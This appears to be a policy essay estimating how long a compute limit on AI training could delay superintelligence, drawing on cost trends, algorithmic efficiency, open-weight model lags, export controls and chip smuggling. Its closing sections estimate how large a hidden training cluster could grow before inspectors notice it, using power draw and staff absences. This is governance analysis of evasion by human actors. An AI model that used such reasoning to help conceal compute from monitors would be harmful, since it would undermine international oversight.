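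The cost of leading the field is rising. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls over time. Superintelligence would be such a level, so a halt has to keep working as the cost of reaching it falls.

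### Why a given capability gets cheaper

As chips improve, a dollar buys more computation. At the rate Belrose used, that amount doubles every 2.5 years, so the same training run costs about a quarter less each year. This lets more people afford to break a legal limit on compute, although the limit itself stays the same because it is set in operations, not dollars.

Developers also find training methods and data that improve performance for the same amount of compute. The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design after 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this change alone cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold.

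Followers can also copy from stronger models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on the same problems but less than half R1's score on a harder science test. The DeepSeek figures come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold, though not ten-fold, across a broad range of abilities.

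Distillation brings a weaker model closer to the level of the model it learns from, but not past it. During a halt, it would help many groups reach the level of the best existing model, but there would be no superintelligence to copy. Better chips and methods are therefore the larger threat to a halt.

If chips improve at Belrose's rate and better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in five years. Hundreds of millions of people live in households that could raise that much. If methods instead improved only 1.5-fold a year, the run would still cost more than $3 million, which thousands of organisations can spend.

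### The cost of running a model

The most widely quoted figure on falling costs is for running models, not training them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over the past three years. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

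How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the achievement is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, and warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A reader pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall.

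*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

None of these prices is the cost of creating a model. A company may spend heavily to train a large model, use it to train a small one, and then sell the small one's answers for almost nothing. The customer can use the small model but could not have built it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year or less before, but the owner of such a card still cannot train the next frontier model. The 13-fold figure would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast a limit on training loses its effect. The figure matters more for AI that does research,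 because lower running costs mean more AI researchers for the same money.

### How fast training needs shrink

Estimates vary widely for how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and cautions that the guess is rough. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, then averages the slopes. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds data and model size fixed, gives an estimate at the low end.

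| Source | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Time to halve | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 18 months | Better algorithms only |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3-fold | 8 months | Better algorithms, inferred from the prices of open models |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 4 months | Algorithms, data and all stages of training |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | Everything that helps a later model match an earlier score |

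The wide range partly reflects poor data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. Ho illustrates the problem with an absurd extrapolation. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Musk's xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold.

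The estimates also measure different things. A later model may match an earlier score because its developers distilled a stronger model or tuned it to the benchmark, and neither would help anyone build something more capable than all existing models. The high estimates better indicate how quickly followers catch up, while the lower ones better indicate how quickly someone could go beyond the frontier during a halt. For going beyond the frontier, the 3-fold rate that Scher and colleagues use is a reasonable middle value, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

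### How far followers trail

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore largely a gap between China and the United States.

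In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by about three months on average. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar lag, using METR data on how long a task each model can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six or seven months earlier.

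The newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

| Followers | Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
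| Open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models | Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity tests (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Days to match a closed model's score (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

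The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored the best open-weight models at 54 on its index in late April and the best closed model at 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). Mozilla reports that the gap was three points by 1 September, though Artificial Analysis may have changed its index in between.

These figures probably understate how far followers are behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are the better test. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

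A follower with a short lag could not necessarily have led, because knowing that something works saves a lot of effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. Followers may also learn from the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did by training on Claude's answers. If the American companies stopped, their followers would lose this help once they caught up. They would then have to find the next improvements themselves, with far less compute, so progress beyond today's frontier would probably be slower than a three-month lag suggests.

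Merely catching up with today's frontier may be dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. A halt on training would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls have probably kept Chinese companies short of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's big data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

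Yet the capability gap has not clearly widened. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying it might be growing. Moonshot then released Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes it as the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1, and says Moonshot built it with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

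Nobody can observe what would have happened without the export controls. Chinese companies might have caught up, or they might have used the extra chips to serve customers. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. That would be equivalent to 75,000 H100s at $40,000 each.

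This evidence is mixed on whether a halt is possible. Chip controls can limit a rival's compute to a fraction of the leader's for years, but a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can still be only months behind.

### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose superintelligence needs 10,000 times as much training compute as the law allows, and better methods cut that requirement by a factor of 3 each year. The legal limit would stop working after about 8 years (log(10,000)/log(3)). If a ban on research slowed the reduction to a factor of 1.5 each year, the limit would work for about 23 years.

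| Yearly shrinkage | Needs 100 times the limit | Needs 10,000 times | Needs 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 23 years | 34 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 60-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The rate of shrinkage matters more than the starting gap. Slowing it from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year gains about 14 years in the middle column, while cutting the legal limit to a hundredth gains only about four years at the 3-fold rate. This is a strong argument for including research in a halt, however unwelcome such a rule would be.

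The calculation makes several assumptions that could fail:

- Superintelligence needs 10,000 times the permitted compute. With the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that means 10²⁸. Nobody knows the true figure. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 was not superintelligent, so with the methods of mid-2025 the need was probably more than 500 times the limit. There is no similar evidence for how much more.
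- The need shrinks steadily. Another advance as large as the Transformer would take almost two years off the 8-year estimate and almost five off the 23-year one. In the other direction, there may be a minimum that no method can beat. If that minimum is above the legal limit, the limit never stops working.
- Training compute determines what a model can do. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which uses no extra training compute, or by improving a model that existed before the halt.
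- Governments leave the limit where it is. They could lower it each year to keep pace with better methods.
- Everyone obeys. A secret project could exceed the limit long before it stopped working for people who kept to the law.

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit, but that would bring ever smaller actors under inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster that needs monitoring shrinks at the same rate as the compute needed for a given capability. Their draft starts at 16 H100s. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips by the third year. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, that would take about seven years. The premise is therefore right about the direction, but the timing depends on whether research continues.

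### Progress without large experiments

A ban on large training runs might itself slow the improvement of methods, because researchers could no longer test ideas at full scale. The best evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

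Researchers took a small modern Transformer and removed improvements one at a time, such as a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made training less than 10 times as efficient, and the researchers estimate that other known improvements add less than another 10-fold. At small scale, they can therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

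The rest of the gain appears to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. In experiments with small models, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers demanded better performance. Developers later found a better balance between model size and the amount of data, which also saved more compute in large runs. By the study's extrapolation to 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the gains it can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

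If that is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from growing budgets, and a cap on training runs would sharply slow that progress. The 1.5-fold rate in the calculation would then be plausible even if some people ignored the ban on research. But there is good reason for caution, because the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP, while the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷. The MIRI draft would let anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without approval, about 10,000 times as much as the largest experiment used.

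Small experiments can also reveal methods that work well at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models to detect that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Researchers under a halt could look for other designs whose performance improves unusually fast with size, then wait for a chance to use them. They would make more mistakes than they do now, because they could not test the designs at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

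Another gap in the evidence is the effect of better data, because the study took its figure for this from other papers. Ho suspects that data accounts for much of the recent progress, since capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate more of it with strong models, and build practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Much of this could continue during a halt, because strong models would still exist to generate the data. A research ban that covered algorithms but not data would therefore omit what may be the larger source of progress.

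### When AI does the research

AI could speed up the search for better methods even if the number of human researchers fell. Economists describe this effect with a number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without new chips.

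Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In February 2026, Ho thought such an explosion was less likely than he had before, because so much past progress had needed larger training runs. He still gave about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in one year. A July report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, covers another obstacle. Even millions of AI researchers may progress slowly if nobody can divide the work among them and combine the results.

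Evidence since then suggests that AI is playing a larger role. In the year to mid-2026, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, went from completing very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of their working days to about 8%. Amodei says AI progress began to accelerate drastically around the summer. Neither shows that *r* is above 1, but estimates from years when humans did nearly all the work are now a poor guide to the future rate.

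A halt would keep AI from getting better at research through large training runs, but today's models could still run. Suppose a research ban holds the fall in the computing power needed to train advanced AI to 1.5-fold a year for five years, and then AI systems doing research in breach of the ban raise the rate to 5-fold. A limit on computing power that would have lasted 23 years at the slower rate would fail after about nine and a half.

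The amount of AI research a rule-breaker could do would depend on chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A halt that let chips keep improving would give secret projects more AI agents to do research every year, as well as faster training.

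### How large a secret project could be

The 8- and 23-year figures assume that everyone obeys the limit. A government with a hidden cluster could train a much larger model than the law allowed, so it would not have to wait as long. The table again assumes that superintelligence needs 10²⁸ FLOP today. It gives the time until a hidden cluster of H100s could do the required training in a single year, and the electricity the cluster would use at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

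| Hidden chips | Power | Wait if the need shrinks 3-fold a year | Wait if it shrinks 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 7 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 5 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 year | 3 years |

A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would use as much electricity as a city of more than 100,000 homes. Outside analysts can already estimate the capacity of Huawei's remote data centre in Horinger, though Huawei may not have tried to hide it. A site with 1,000 chips would use only about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, which its operators could attribute to a factory or university. If inspectors could reliably find any site with more than 1,000 chips, a single hidden site would need about five years if research continued, or 14 if a ban on research succeeded.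 Several hidden sites working together would need less time.

The AI Futures Project estimates for Plan A that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute across all secret sites combined. If the world's stock were equivalent to 20 million H100s, for illustration, that would be the equivalent of 20,000 to 280,000 H100s. The amount grows with the world's stock, so each year that chip production continues before a deal allows a larger secret project after it. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

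The table implies that 20,000 H100s would be enough after two and a half years at the faster rate. Yet Alexander reports that a secret project with a share of compute in that range would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The estimates differ mainly because, in the table, better methods come from outside and use none of the project's resources. If nobody else were publishing them, a secret project would have to discover them with its own staff and chips, and experiments would use up much of its compute. The decade is the better estimate if a research ban works, and the table is more accurate if other people's discoveries keep leaking out.

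Staff can also reveal a secret project. A frontier project now depends on hundreds of specialists. Other governments would probably notice if they disappeared from conferences and company payrolls, and any of them might talk. AI that can do their work would make detection harder. A project that replaced 200 researchers with AI agents would have fewer possible informants, but it would also have to hide the chips needed to run the agents.
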